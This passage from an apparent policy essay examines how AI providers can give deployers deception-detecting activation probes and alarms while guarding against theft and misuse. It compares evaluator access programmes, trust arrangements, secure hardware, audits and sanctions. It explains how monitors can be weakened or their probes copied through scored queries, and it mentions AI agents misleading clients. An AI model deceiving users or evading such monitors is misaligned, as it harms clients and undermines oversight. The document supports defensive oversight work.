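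Even a 1% estimate of the risk may be too low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, handles sensitive information for several AI companies and has strong reason to protect it. In a security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but calls both near misses. A typical deployer has more staff, more contractors and less reason to think about model theft.

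Time limits that suit an evaluator don't suit the bank either. An evaluator can finish in a few weeks and then lose its account, but the bank needs its deception score for as long as its agent talks to clients, so a thief who gets in has years to collect data. The company can also read an evaluator's report before publication, whereas the bank's software receives each score automatically and acts on it within seconds.

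Deployers are easier to serve than evaluators in one respect, because they may need less access. Evaluators need broad access because they look for dangers nobody has thought of yet. The bank only wants to know whether its agent is misleading clients, and one fixed score may be enough for that.

### Ember and NDIF

Ember and NDIF gave outsiders two different kinds of access to the internals of models with public weights.

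Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024. It let customers send text to Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B and see which sparse-autoencoder features were active. Customers could also strengthen or weaken features to change the model's replies. In one demonstration, Goodfire used three features, including "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", to classify the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy.

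Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and it filtered the model's inputs and outputs. Safety researchers could request the missing features, and Goodfire considered each request. These measures made casual misuse harder but couldn't stop a determined person, who could download Llama and train an autoencoder. Removing such features would work much better on a closed model, but it would also take away some of the features an overseer wants most. A bank looking for malicious behaviour, for example, needs a feature that responds to it.

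Goodfire ended support for Ember's API in February 2026, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser. Companies that train or fine-tune their own models can request access to its newer platform, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast transcript from The Cognitive Revolution, gives the price as $1,000 a month per user. Goodfire doesn't need to hide activations from a company that owns the model, so the newer platform avoids the security problem without solving it.

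The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) explains that a researcher writes a short program saying which layer to read or change, and the service runs those steps during the model's computation. The service returns only the results the researcher chose to save. Its first purpose was to let academics study open models too large for their own computers, such as Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters.

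Bau also considers closed models, and proposes limiting how much data can leave the service. Such a limit protects weights well but small secrets very poorly. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes. If all users together could download 5 gigabytes a day, copying the model would use up the whole allowance for 162 days, and the operator would surely notice. At that model's width of 16,384, the same daily allowance would cover one layer's activations for about 150 texts of 1,000 tokens. It would do nothing to protect a linear probe of that width, because the 16,385 scores needed to copy one take up only about 33 kilobytes.

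NDIF's users can also change activations, which would help someone trying to extract weights from a closed model. A provider that copied NDIF's design would be safer accepting only programs from an approved list.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and workspace. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the team's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own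 risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few agreed categories, including details of its models' architecture.

OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme involves four organisations, each with a separate scope. The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator works with | Activations |
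|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and conversations with staff | Not specified |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform | Almost certainly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Not specified |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Not specified |
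| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, transcripts and internal tests | Not specified |

METR shares tools with Anthropic's risk teams, so it may well be able to see activation-based results if those teams use them. Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is the only one described as work on model internals. OpenAI says the aims are to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but the arrangement does show that a provider will let an outside firm examine a closed model's internals if the firm's researchers work inside the provider.

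In its other terms, OpenAI wanted considerable control in return for access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's premises and devices, with staff OpenAI must approve. Transluce takes no payment, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and says its access is not "employee-like". Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

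Critics consider this access too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

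Giving an evaluator deep access doesn't guarantee that the public can check its conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say that the redactions mattered, so readers at least know that they are being asked to take much of the key evidence on trust.

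None of this replaces a deployer's own monitoring. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for monitoring a model throughout its development, because tests of the finished version come too late for some dangers. The bank's problem starts after development, when it uses the finished model with its own prompts, tools and clients.

### Getting the benefit without the signal

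A deployer mainly wants to know when something has gone wrong, and someone else could read the activations on its behalf. Each such arrangement requires the deployer to trust different people.

| Arrangement | Who can read the activations | What the deployer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The provider runs the monitor and sends alarms | Provider | The probe works, is switched on, and has an honest threshold |
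| An outside firm runs it inside the provider's systems | Provider and firm | The firm is competent and independent, and the provider shows it the real traffic |
| An outside firm receives the activations | Provider and firm | The same, and the firm keeps clients' conversations safe |
| The monitor runs in secure hardware | Ideally nobody | The chip is sound, and someone competent has checked the program |

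Alarms from the provider are the simplest option, and OpenAI's misalignment monitor already works this way without using activations. The provider has an interest in a monitor that raises few alarms, but the bank can test for that. Suppose the provider advertises a catch rate of 43%. The bank instructs a test copy of its agent to mislead imaginary clients in 200 conversations, and expects about 86 alarms. Chance alone would rarely push the number below 72, so 60 alarms would be a good reason to complain. A model that lies on instruction may be easier to catch than one that lies unprompted, so the test can't confirm the advertised rate for real traffic. Monthly tests would still reveal whether someone had switched off or weakened the monitor, as long as the provider couldn't tell them from ordinary use.

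An outside firm has less reason to report favorably on the model, but that depends on who pays it. If the provider pays, the firm may worry about losing the contract, and if the deployers pay, the provider can still cut off the firm's access. Brundage and colleagues suggest rules for auditors that would also suit monitoring firms. Auditors should disclose financial ties, and people should wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation scheme and a body that checks the auditors. Where the firm works matters a great deal to the bank, because a firm that takes activations out of the provider's systems holds something close to its clients' conversations, whereas a firm working inside those systems needs to send out only alarms.

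Secure hardware would replace some of this trust with a technical check. It usually takes the form of an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, the bank requests a fingerprint of the program loaded in the enclave. The chip computes this short code, which would change if anyone altered the program, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. If the fingerprint matches one that an auditor has published, the bank knows that the agreed model and probe are running. The bank could also load its own probe without showing it to the provider.

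An enclave protects the calculation but doesn't limit what the output reveals. If the bank could choose its probes freely and see their scores, it could still recover full activations. The program inside the enclave would therefore have to enforce the same caps as an ordinary API. A correct fingerprint also wouldn't show that the probe works well. The technology is still immature for this purpose. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves need all parties online at the same time and that such tools have to become more efficient for large computations. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a provider prove that an alarm came from a particular model and probe without revealing either, are similarly immature.

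For now, the most practical choice is probably a monitor that the provider runs and an evaluator tests. METR has already stress-tested one of OpenAI's monitors, and the two plan to do so again. An evaluator could publish a probe's error rates on different kinds of input without releasing any activations. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse once their assumptions no longer hold. A probe would then need retesting after every change to the model, because even routine fine-tuning can make it unreliable.

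### What terms can enforce

The conditions for releasing a signal should depend on what it reveals. A deployer that receives only alarms hardly needs more checks than any other customer. A deployer that wants its own probes needs nearly the same access that evaluators get at Access Level 3, so a provider could reasonably set similar conditions, such as limiting access to named staff, fixing an end date and requiring a secure place to work.

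Many other limits depend on identity checks. A cap on the number of probe directions does little if one person can open 400 accounts, and banning a customer doesn't work if they can return under a new name. Checking company registration and ownership would have made the distillation campaigns run through false accounts slower and more expensive. But such a check can't reveal a genuine company's intentions, and it doesn't detect a reseller's hidden customers or a thief using the company's API key.

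A provider can enforce a ban on using scores in training mainly when the training happens on its own platform. Suppose 5% of a deployer's conversations normally score above 0.5. If the deployer uploads 100 of them for fine-tuning and none scores above 0.5, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). The deployer may have filtered by score, or it may have read the conversations and removed the bad ones, as a careful company should, so the provider should ask before accusing it. If the deployer trains a different model on its own machines, the provider can't see the training and can sue over a breach only if an employee or a leaked document reveals it.

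Logs let a provider reconstruct an attack and trace a leak to an account. They record what a customer asked for, but the provider usually has to guess why. Logs can also create a security risk, because stored activations can reveal deleted conversations. To reduce this risk, a provider could keep only the scores, the times and a fingerprint of each text. Identical texts have identical fingerprints, so the provider would still notice if someone sent the same conversation 20 times to average out noise, but not if they changed a comma each time.

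Audits can uncover things that logs can't, such as who inside the bank can see the scores and whether anyone has copied them elsewhere. But audits are slow, and a provider that audits 50 of its 5,000 deployers at random each year audits each one once a century on average. Even if an audit always caught a cheat, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times a year's gain from cheating to make cheating unprofitable on average. More frequent audits of the deployers that receive the most detailed signals would help. Deployers should also want the provider to be audited, since they can't otherwise check what it tells them about its probes.

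Withdrawing access is the only sanction that a provider can apply immediately and without going to court. It stops new scores, but the provider can't take back scores a customer has already saved or a copy of a probe trained on them. Making access expire unless someone renews it also deals with forgotten accounts. Withdrawal can badly hurt honest deployers too. If the bank's scores stopped overnight because of a mistaken suspicion, its agent would keep handling payments with nobody warned of deception, and a company with oversight duties under the EU AI Act would have to find a substitute quickly. A provider could cut off the scores first and keep sending alarms while it investigates, since alarms are much less useful to a thief and the bank would miss them most.
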